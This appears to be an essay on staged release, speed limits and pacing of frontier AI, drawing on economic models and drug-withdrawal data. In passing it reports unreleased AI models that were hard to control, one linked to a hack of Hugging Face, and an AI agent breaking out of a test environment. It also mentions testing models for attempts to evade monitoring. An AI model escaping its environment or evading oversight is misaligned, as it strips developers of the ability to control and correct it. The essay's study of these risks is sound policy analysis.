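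For slow harms, restricting a model by sector has an advantage over approving or rejecting it as a whole, because a general-purpose model could be available for programming while schools wait for evidence about learning. But the regulator would need to know before the harm appears which sectors have the most to lose. It would also have to stop people from using a general product for a restricted purpose. Banning a school from contracting with a provider does not stop a pupil from using the same chatbot at home.

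Some economists would rather make firms pay for harm after it occurs. Gans finds that liability often does better than restrictions imposed in advance. Acemoglu and Lensman exclude taxes charged after a disaster from their analysis, partly because firms may not believe the threat, since by then every firm that can switch back will have done so and the tax would not change what anyone uses.

### Whether waiting brings information

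In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology, so it can learn just by waiting. In their 2.6% example, nobody uses the technology for the first 18 years, yet the probability of disaster falls from 20% to 9% over that time. If the probability had stayed at 20%, the first sector would have waited until about year 37.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, which researchers can try out in a laboratory. It is much less reasonable for harms to users, because waiting 18 years without any users would reveal little about the effects of using the technology for that long. If people can learn only from use, as in Gans's model, the planner learns nothing by waiting.

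The model assumes that the planner notices a disaster as soon as it begins, so detection lag weakens the argument further. If evidence of harm took ten years to appear, 20 years without visible harm would rule out only harm that began in the first ten. The right probability in year 20 would then be 13% instead of 8%.

Supporters of waiting can reply that researchers can learn without mass use, by studying small groups, earlier models or countries that adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that, where early use helps people learn, it may make sense to experiment in a few sectors. But such experiments are already a departure from waiting. They also make the case for delay depend on having a research programme, since a pause without studies has most of the drawbacks of caution and few of its benefits.

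### The cost of delay and rivals who do not wait

Delay loses little of the benefit in the model. If no disaster is coming, the middling sector that waits until year 35 still keeps 88% of the present value it would have gained by adopting at once, because the benefits keep growing forever and the planner discounts them at only 4%. But real people have limited lifespans. A worker of 40 would be 75 when the sector adopted, and a patient who needed a new treatment in year ten would get nothing from adoption in year 35.

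At 3.8% growth, waiting sacrifices far more output. By year 30 the new technology is 72% more productive than the old, and 86% of sectors still don't use it. The planner initially thought there was an 80% chance that no disaster was coming, and if none was, people give up that output without any benefit. The model may also overstate the damage that waiting avoids, since it assumes that a sector that gets stuck never finds a remedy. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation or anything else prevented misuse.

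Winter and Bullock also object to precaution because strict rules may drive development to countries with less oversight, and because the principle gives little guidance on what to regulate when nobody knows what the danger is. They propose that governments prepare to regulate instead, by requiring reports from developers, protecting whistleblowers and building the ability to test models. This could shorten both detection lag and action lag with little burden on developers. However, it would not reduce the number of people exposed in the meantime, so a slow harm would keep building up.

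People who want a halt accept much of the objection about rivals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They conclude that a halt has to be global, and propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Inspectors would track the specialised chips that training needs. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist and that the agreement would forgo some beneficial AI, but they think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the agreement.

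That trade-off does not apply to slow harms, few of which threaten extinction. But rivals are also less of a problem with these harms. A country that keeps chatbots out of its classrooms protects its own pupils even if other countries allow them, and it can learn from what happens in those countries' schools, though its companies may lose business.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also wait by using a model internally without releasing it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described internal tests in which the models were difficult or impossible to control. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the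 companies should stop training new ones.

Keeping a model internal protects the public from harms that come from using it, such as dependence or lost skills, but it does not prevent harm by the model itself. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

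Internal use also keeps information from outsiders. ARI and other signatories complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents of losing control of unreleased models. Staff may learn how a model behaves, but they are few, technically skilled and paid to use it, so the company can learn little from their experience about the model's effects on children or lonely people. If the company later releases the model, those effects will be little better understood than when training ended.

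Some benefits can still reach the public while a model is withheld. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and anyone can read a proof without access to the model. Mills reports that some people see keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling products for fields such as science and mathematics as a solution. This would sacrifice fewer benefits than a complete halt, but would leave a few companies to decide which benefits to share.

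The precautionary answer is to require approval before internal use as well. ARI and the other groups asked for models to be examined before both internal and external deployment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes requiring approval even earlier, before training. The regulator would then have to judge a model before it existed, based on its expected capabilities and on the developer's security and plans for testing.

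## The case for expanding in steps under a speed limit

Supporters of the third view would let people use a frontier model early but cap how fast its use can grow, and raise the cap only when the evidence supports it. This approach combines OpenAI's point that some faults appear only in real use with the precautionary worry that wide use may be hard to undo. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, model this approach mathematically in *Technology Speed Limits*.

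### Learning in two ways at once

In Gans's model, people learn about a technology only by using it, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's, they learn only as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows both. In each period t, a firm chooses a level l, which can represent the number of users or how far the firm has developed the technology. What people know depends on both l and t, and a rise in either can only add to it.

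The two kinds of learning can also interact. A month of use by millions and five years of use by a few hundred may both look harmless, even if five years of use by millions would cause harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed. New evidence can also change the meaning of old evidence, as when doctors realise that complaints they had dismissed were the first symptoms of a drug's side effect.

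The technology is either good or dangerous, and at first nobody knows which. A higher level of deployment increases society's gain if the technology is good and its loss if it is dangerous. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but has different interests. It may bear only part of the damage or collect an outsized share of the gains, so it is more willing to gamble than society is. If society's payoff is v, the firm's is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function with g(0) = 0.

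In the model, the firm can raise the level or hold it, but never lower it. A regulator can therefore limit the damage only by keeping the level low until people know more.

Koh and Sanguanmoo compare all the taxes, subsidies and caps a regulator could use, and recommend an adaptive speed limit. The firm may choose any level up to the current cap without paying anything. The regulator bases the cap on the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only the evidence it has. The cap can rise after good news and stays where it is after bad news.

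### A numerical example

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being harmful. Giving it to everyone brings society a net gain of 1 a year if it is safe and a net loss of 3 a year if it is harmful, so the expected value of a year of full use is (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2. Giving it to 10% of people has a tenth of these effects, but it reveals by the end of the year whether the model is harmful. The model lasts two years, and the second year counts for 0.9 as much as the first.

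Releasing the model to everyone at once is worth 0.2 + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.38. Starting with 10% brings only 0.02 in the first year. In the second year, there is an 80% chance that the model is safe and everyone gets it, and a 20% chance that it is harmful and the first 10% still have it, at a loss of 0.3. The second year is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.06 = 0.74, or 0.67 after discounting, and the total is 0.69.

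A firm that collects all the gains but bears only a third of the damage would prefer full release, because full release is worth 1.14 to the firm and the small start only 0.76. The regulator therefore has to impose a cap.

The table shows the value to society of each first-year choice under three conditions, assuming that nobody learns anything unless someone uses the model.

| First-year users | Use cannot be reversed | Use can be reversed for free | No evidence in the first year |
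|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Everyone | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.38 |

If people could stop using a model without loss once it proved harmful, the best choice would be to release it to everyone, as in Gans's reversible case. When withdrawal is impossible, the cap is valuable because it limits how many people are stuck with a harmful model.

The last column shows that if the harm is too slow to appear within the year, the cap postpones the benefits without revealing the harm. Holding the cap for longer can solve this. Suppose the model lasts three years and the evidence takes two years to arrive. Staying at 10% for two years is then worth 0.64, compared with 0.54 for releasing to everyone at once. Opening to everyone after one year is worth only 0.36, because it delays the benefits but ends the cap before the evidence arrives.

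### What the two theorems establish

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that the adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee. Whatever the firm privately learns, and however its interests differ from society's within the model, society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. No rule can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

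The harder part of the proof is showing that society does not lose out when a better-informed firm expands more slowly than the cap allows. The firm is more willing to gamble than society is, so if it thinks holding back is worthwhile, society has at least as much reason to want the same.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator would stick to its rule. Governments often announce a policy and later change it when that becomes convenient, and firms that expect this may act accordingly. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator can never switch to another rule that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. They prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee.

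Any other rule with the same guarantee must contain the same cap, with taxes or subsidies added. A regulator might charge firms that stay far below the cap, to encourage them to expand. Later it would want to drop the charge, because it discourages a firm from stopping when it gets bad news. With only a cap, the regulator has no tax or subsidy to drop, so it does not need a law that prevents it from changing the rule.

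The result assumes a regulator that wants what is best for society, but lobbyists could persuade a government to raise the cap too soon. The regulator must also be able to estimate the benefits and damage, which nobody can do well for a harm no one has thought of.

The proof also assumes that the firm loses something if its technology is dangerous. But a company could profit from a companion chatbot that makes its users lonelier. It would then expand to the cap whatever it privately knew, so society would depend entirely on the regulator's own evidence.

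Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be, who should decide them or how to enforce them. They also think it may be too early for any policy. In their view, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

### The steps of a staged release

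To turn a speed limit into a release plan, a developer has to decide in advance who gets access at each step, what to measure, how long the step lasts and which result stops expansion. A plan for a general-purpose chatbot might look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

| Who gets access | What the developer measures | Minimum time | What stops expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 staff and outside testers | Dangerous abilities, attempts to evade monitoring, attacks on safeguards | 1 month | A tester defeats a safeguard and nobody can repair it |
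| 50 vetted organisations | Errors and security incidents in real work | 3 months | A serious incident without a known cause |
| 10,000 volunteers, chosen at random from 20,000 applicants | Writing and reasoning without AI, loneliness, hours of use | 1 year | Users do worse than the applicants still waiting, by a margin set beforehand |
| 200,000 people, including whole schools and workplaces | Grading, hiring and training, including effects on non-users | 2 years | Institutions report damage that they cannot correct |
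| Everyone who accepts the terms | Incidents and long-term effects | No end date | A harm that justifies restriction or withdrawal |

The order matters because each step should catch the harms that would be worst at the next. Testers first look for dangers that a single malicious user could exploit, because a year-long study of volunteers' writing skills would be pointless if the model could quickly be turned into a weapon. Choosing applicants at random at the third step gives the developer a fair comparison, because those still waiting were just as eager to use the chatbot as those who got access. People who are not eager to use it would differ from users in other ways.

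A developer should decide what result would stop expansion before it sees any data. Otherwise, a company with a product to sell can find reasons to discount a bad result. Missing data should also stop expansion, or the company could expand faster by measuring less.

The larger the step, the more damage an undetected harm can do before the next review. If none of n users suffers a particular harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A next step with ten times as many users should then produce no more than about 30 cases, but one with a thousand times as many could produce up to about 3,000. This calculation covers only harms that appear before the step ends. Whether real steps could last long enough to reveal slower harms is a separate question.

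### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known restricted release of 2026 began in April, when Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and kept it from the public. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, writes that the model is general-purpose and that Anthropic considered it so good at cybersecurity research that the software industry needed time to prepare. Governments have asked for some other releases to start narrowly, but Anthropic chose this restriction itself.

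Partners in the programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that they could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products before attackers had a similar model. The website mythos.one lists more than 40 other organisations and $100 million in usage credits. Willison notes that by the time Anthropic announced the programme, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

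The restriction on this model never ended. *What is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes Anthropic as having no plans to make it "generally available", though the company eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of that class safely at scale. According to mythos.one, successor models came out in two versions on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. The public version, Fable 5, passed high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lifted those safeguards in some fields for trusted partners.

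Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next generation. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, from mythos.one, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 has been public since 1 September, and Mythos 5.1 is for vetted organisations. Mythos Preview remained open only to Glasswing partners. The public therefore got most of the new capability within months, while access to its most dangerous uses remained restricted.

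The case supports staging as a way to allow time for repairs. Anthropic already knew the main danger in April, so the delay was useful mostly because software makers could fix flaws during it. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to cover this benefit by letting a dangerous technology become safe over time, at a rate that stays the same or falls as use increases. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule in the extended model. The benefit depends on the partners fixing the flaws they find, and on rivals not releasing an equally capable model first.

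Project Glasswing revealed little about slow harms, because its users were security specialists and only nine weeks passed before Fable 5 opened to the public.

### Proposals to slow development

In late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on how fast companies build stronger models, rather than on how fast the public adopts them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he thinks is neither feasible nor desirable.

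The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster without people in control. Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

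Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models lie between the start of self-improvement and dangerously capable AI. Waits of 14 days would then add 12 weeks. The waits Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, a more serious delay.

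Altman and Brockman's proposal is closer to Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule, because the limit would move with the evidence. They want OpenAI and its rivals to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities, and to pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

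OpenAI argues that only shared rules can keep careful companies from falling behind. In September, after an AI agent broke out of a test environment, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, and it says it lost ground to competitors as a result. But the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator decides all of these things.

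None of these limits would slow public adoption of a model that complied with them. During Amodei's waiting period, a company could sell the new model to anyone. Under Altman and Brockman's plan, a model just below the threshold could reach a billion people on its first day. The proposals could still help with slow harms by giving researchers longer to study each model, but a delay of weeks or months makes little difference to a study that takes years.

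### Perplexity as a speedometer

OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. With a perplexity of 4, a model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

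*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If a limit were set 0.05 below the current loss, developers would reach it in about four months at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one. A fixed limit could therefore start to bind much sooner than it would have a year earlier.

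Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but saw three problems with using loss as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from feedback on tasks such as solving problems and writing code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

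The second problem is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that companies could use the delay to find better training methods. Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

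Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept most of these criticisms but still support the limit. They point out that a model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch a trick that crude, and companies could improve the standard over time. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better methods without using them. Once someone relaxed the limit, broke it or got around it by theft, progress could jump to nearly where it would have been without the limit.

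Larsen and colleagues note that delaying deployment causes a similar build-up, which is also a problem for staged release. If a company holds a model at 10,000 users for a year while building three better ones, it will want to release the newest, not the one it has studied. The evidence may then be about a model nobody will use. Capping public use works better if companies also slow development, or if they test whether results from one model carry over to the next.

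### When other safeguards are good

Staging may add little if a developer does everything else well. Suppose its tests bring out a model's dangerous abilities before release, and it leaves a safety margin in case the tests missed something. Suppose also that its safeguards withstand attack and its staff monitor requests and fine-tuning data for misuse. Outsiders could then do little harm with the model even if everyone got it on the same day. If the model is also only slightly better than those already on sale, a gradual release has no large jump in capability to smooth out.

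This argument was stronger when most new models were small advances. But Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, compared with 42.3% for Anthropic's previous frontier model. The argument also requires every other safeguard to work. OpenAI's tests of its long-horizon model did not catch everything, and staging limits how many people a missed fault can reach.

Expanding in stages has drawbacks. Glasswing's partners could secure their products while firms outside the programme waited, and a company that chooses its first users can favour its best customers. But a small first group makes it easier to ask for real consent. A developer can tell 10,000 volunteers that it is looking for unknown harms and let them leave at any time, which it can hardly do with a billion customers.

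Even perfect protection against misuse would not prevent most slow harms, because they come from people using a model as its developer intended. A pupil who asks for help with every essay breaks no rule, and a monitor for cyberattacks or weapons would not flag the requests. To learn how this use affects pupils, researchers have to compare those who use the model with those who don't, and general release makes the second group hard to find.

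## Whether a limited release can reveal harms that take years

A limited release can reveal a slow harm only if people use the model for at least as long as the harm takes to appear. Adding users makes rare harms easier to find but does not shorten the time a slow harm takes to appear.

### Scale and time

If a model harms one user in 10,000, the chance that none of n users is harmed is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. A release to 30,000 people therefore has a 95% chance of producing at least one case. Drug-safety specialists call the underlying 3/n calculation the rule of three, and it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

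The calculation assumes that all 30,000 people have used the model long enough to suffer the harm. The table shows the chance of at least one case for different latencies and review dates.

| Users | Harm appears in the first month, review after 1 year | Harm takes 5 years, review after 1 year | Harm takes 5 years, review after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0% | 95% |
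| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0% | almost 100% |

Total user-years don't show how long each person used a model. Sixty thousand people using it for a month and a thousand people using it for five years both amount to 5,000 user-years, but only the second group could reveal a harm that takes five years to appear. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

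A larger release helps a little in detecting slow harms, because the delay varies from person to person. Suppose a harm eventually affects one user in 100, after five years on average, and the delays follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. About one case in 740 would appear within two years. A release to a million people would produce 13 or 14 cases by then, while a release to 10,000 would probably produce none. But researchers would have to recognise those few cases among a million people, and if the damage was already done, about 10,000 users would eventually suffer the harm.

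For harms such as loneliness or poor writing, the harder problem is recognizing them as effects of AI, because they are also common among people who never use it. Researchers can't tell from a single case whether AI was the cause, so they have to compare rates between users and non-users. If 10% of non-users and 12% of users become seriously lonely within five years, a study needs about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a tenth of the participants drop out each year, it has to start with about 6,500 in each group. A staged release could supply that many people if one stage lasted five years.

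### What a quiet period is worth

Acemoglu and Lensman's model shows how little a short quiet period should reassure anyone. Their article does not give the figures that follow, which come from putting shorter periods into their formula. With their starting probability of 20% and average wait of 20 years, the probability of a disaster after 90 quiet days is

0.2 × 0.988 / (0.2 × 0.988 + 0.8) = 0.198,

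or 19.8%. Ten quiet years reduce it to 13%, and halving it takes about 16 years. A developer that reviews a release every three months should therefore hardly change its mind about a slow disaster at any one review.

Latency is a more serious problem for Gans's argument for adopting AI in order to learn. His example can be changed, again with figures that are not his own, so that no sign of harm can appear in the first period. The planner then starts the second period with the same beliefs as the first. Full adoption in both periods is worth (1 + δ)(b − μd), which is positive only if μ is below b/d. The highest probability of harm at which the planner should adopt falls from 0.39 to 0.25, the same as without learning. At μ = 0.3, adopting for one period was worth 0.43 when that period could reveal harm. It now loses 0.2, because the expected harm exceeds the benefit and the planner cannot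 yet learn anything from adopting.

The argument weakens gradually as early evidence becomes less likely. If full use of a harmful system had a 50% chance of revealing the harm in the first period, the cut-off for adoption would be a 0.30 probability of harm. With a 10% chance, it would be 0.26. A planner who thought the probability of harm was 0.2 would still adopt in all these cases, but only for the benefits. If there are more than two periods, early use regains some value, because when the delay before harm appears depends on use, it begins only once somebody starts using the system.

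### What drug trials can rule out

Medicines are the best-documented case of testing in stages followed by wide use. Drug regulators set separate requirements for the number of people in a trial and the duration of treatment. For drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening, the standard is *Population Exposure* (1995) from ICH, an international body that harmonises the rules for testing medicines. ICH expects about 1,500 people to take a new drug during testing, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. If none of the 100 has a serious reaction, the true rate over a year is probably no higher than 3%, by the rule of three. ICH does not expect trials to describe reactions rarer than one in 1,000, and normally asks for no data beyond the first year.

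These durations are based partly on evidence that most drug reactions first occur within a few months. That evidence is about how chemicals affect bodies, so it may be a poor guide to how fast people lose skills or form attachments.

Trials are about as large as ICH recommends. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 medicines that the EU approved from 2011 to 2023. Excluding drugs for rare diseases, the median medicine had been tested on 1,787 people. A reaction that none of them suffered could still affect one patient in 600. Of the 154 medicines in this group meant for chronic use, 73% met ICH's one-year criterion. The public reports gave no one-year figure for more than half of the rest.

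### How long harmful medicines stayed on sale

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) is a study of prescription medicines that regulators or manufacturers took off the market, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. The table gives the median delays.

| Interval | All 462 products | Products launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
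| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Among the newer products, about a quarter had a published report within a year of launch, and another quarter had none for at least ten years. A one-year step in a staged release would have ended before most of the first reports appeared.

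The time to the first report covers the latency and the beginning of the detection lag, since some patients had probably suffered the reaction before anyone published a case. The time from that report to withdrawal covers the rest of the detection lag, plus the action lag. Products whose reactions were reported quickly did not leave the market any sooner after the first report. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators found it hard to establish causes and acted inconsistently once reports came in. For 71% of the products, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, which describe individual patients and usually cannot establish what caused their illness.

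A study that starts from withdrawn products can measure delays, but it cannot show how many medicines are harmful, and it misses harms that nobody traced to a medicine. It also makes recent drugs look better monitored than they were. A medicine launched in 2005 could enter the study only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, so medicines launched that year but withdrawn later are missing. This may explain part of the apparent improvement in monitoring.

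Regulators were often slow even when patients had died. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), found 95 drugs that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn over deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% left the market within a year of the first reported death, but 47% stayed for more than two years. Deaths are easier to date than most side effects, so the study measures response times well. Some delays may have been justified, because 83% of the withdrawals rested on case reports and the drug may not have caused every death. Sometimes the withdrawal itself provided evidence of harm. After regulators removed the supplement L-tryptophan in 1989, new cases of the rare syndrome that studies had linked to it fell sharply.

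*How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) followed all 528 new drugs that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009. By October 2013, 22 of them (4.2%) had left the market, after a median of 1,271 days, or about three and a half years. Synthetic salmon calcitonin, a hormone treatment, was on sale for 21 years before Canada withdrew it because of cancers. The newest drugs in the study had less than four years of follow-up, so a problem that slow to emerge would not yet have appeared in them. The 4.2% is therefore a minimum for the share of new drugs that fail, and it also leaves out harmful drugs that stayed on the market with a warning.

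The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants some drugs accelerated approval based on indirect measures of benefit, while companies continue to study them. This is the closest of these cases to a staged release. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), with a median of 2.2 years to the first action. Most of the actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons.

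The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs that went through ordinary approval, so it cannot show whether early approval led to more safety problems. But it gives some reason to believe that looking for harm uncovers more of it. The FDA required follow-up studies of benefit to include safety analyses for 13 drugs, and 12 of them had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. However, the FDA may have required these analyses for drugs it was already worried about.

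Safety problems seem to emerge after approval more often in drugs for long-term use. Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, followed 214 American drugs for rare diseases for a median of 6.7 years. None was withdrawn for safety reasons, but 69% had safety-related changes to their labels. In the first five years, drugs for long-term use had 2.8 times the rate of such changes. Harm that builds up with use would explain this, but another explanation may be that patients with fast-moving diseases die before a late reaction can appear.

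### When the model changes during the study

A drug keeps the same formula for decades, so doctors can connect a patient's illness with a pill taken ten years earlier. AI models rarely stay in use long enough for that. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 after 16 months and that OpenAI has scheduled the base version of GPT-5 to retire on 11 December 2026, also after 16 months. The paper warns that providers may also change a model without notice while keeping its name.

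Even studies much shorter than five years often test outdated models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) found in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. Half of the trials did not specify which version they had used. In the comparative evaluations that *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined, the median model was 15.6 months old, and 91% of the models whose lineage could be traced already had a successor.

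Medical researchers could close much of this gap by choosing newer models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of the randomised trials had studied a model family that its developer no longer updated. Trials of current families were no further behind than other kinds of study, though there were only 22 such trials. For slow harms, starting with a newer model is not enough, because the study has to continue after that model has been replaced. New families arrive every six to nine months, so five years of use would span seven to ten of them.

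Researchers can study years of AI use only if they can count a succession of models as one exposure. Whether they can depends on how the harm comes about. Smokers change brands, but researchers can still count their years of smoking because all the brands produce tobacco smoke. Writing practice lost to AI use adds up across models in the same way. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that a model's age alone does not show how durable a mechanism is.

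Emotional dependence is a harder case because it may vary with features that developers change, such as a model's memory, its voice or how readily it agrees with people. Pooling data from different models can then hide the harmful one. Suppose a quarter of users have a model that raises the rate of dependence from 10% to 18%, while the other models have no effect. The combined rate rises only from 10% to 12%, which looks like a small effect of AI in general. Researchers already often generalise this way. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited draw conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of about particular models.

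When a related drug has caused late reactions, guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) call for a larger or longer study of the new drug. By the same reasoning, evidence that users became dependent on one companion chatbot would justify longer testing of its successors, even if they were built differently. A good record for the old chatbot would be a weaker reason to shorten the tests, because the new one might have a feature that the old one lacked.

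Another option, suggested by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, is to design trials from the start so that the model can be replaced. Researchers could randomly give some people access to whatever model is current, and record which version each person uses, with which features and for how long. When a new model arrives, they could keep some participants on the old one for a few months and compare the two groups. The trial would then measure the effect of continued access to AI, which is what a school needs to know when deciding whether to allow chatbots. It would be less useful to a regulator deciding which model to withdraw.

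If a harm takes five years to appear, a developer ought to limit a kind of use, such as companion chatbots for children, rather than each model separately. A limit on a use can stay in place while the models change. If the limit applies to each model, the observation period restarts with every release and never reaches five years.

### What staging can still do about slow harms

A staged release can give early warning of a slow harm because the first users are exposed before everyone else. Suppose 10,000 people start using a companion chatbot today and the public starts a year later. If the harm takes five years to appear, it should show up in the first group a year before it reaches the public. This warning is useful only if somebody is still following the first group and later users have a similar enough model. A year may also be too short. Among medicines launched after 1960 and later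 withdrawn, the median time from the first report of harm to withdrawal was three years. Regulators working at that speed would act two years after the harm began to appear in the public.

Staging also limits how many people are hurt by a harm that is discovered late. If a harm affects one user in 100 after five years, it will eventually hurt about 100 people in a release to 10,000 and a million in a release to 100 million. The painkiller rofecoxib was the tenth most prescribed medicine in Canada in 2003, according to Lexchin, a year before it left the market because of cardiovascular harm. A cap on the number of patients would have exposed fewer people to that harm, even if nobody had found the problem sooner.

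A limited release leaves a group of people who do not use the system to compare with users, and this is the benefit that is hardest to recover later. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that only continuous monitoring after release can detect harms that accumulate, such as dependency and loss of skills. Tests before release certainly cannot detect them. But monitoring only users may show that they become lonelier without showing whether they would have become lonelier anyway.

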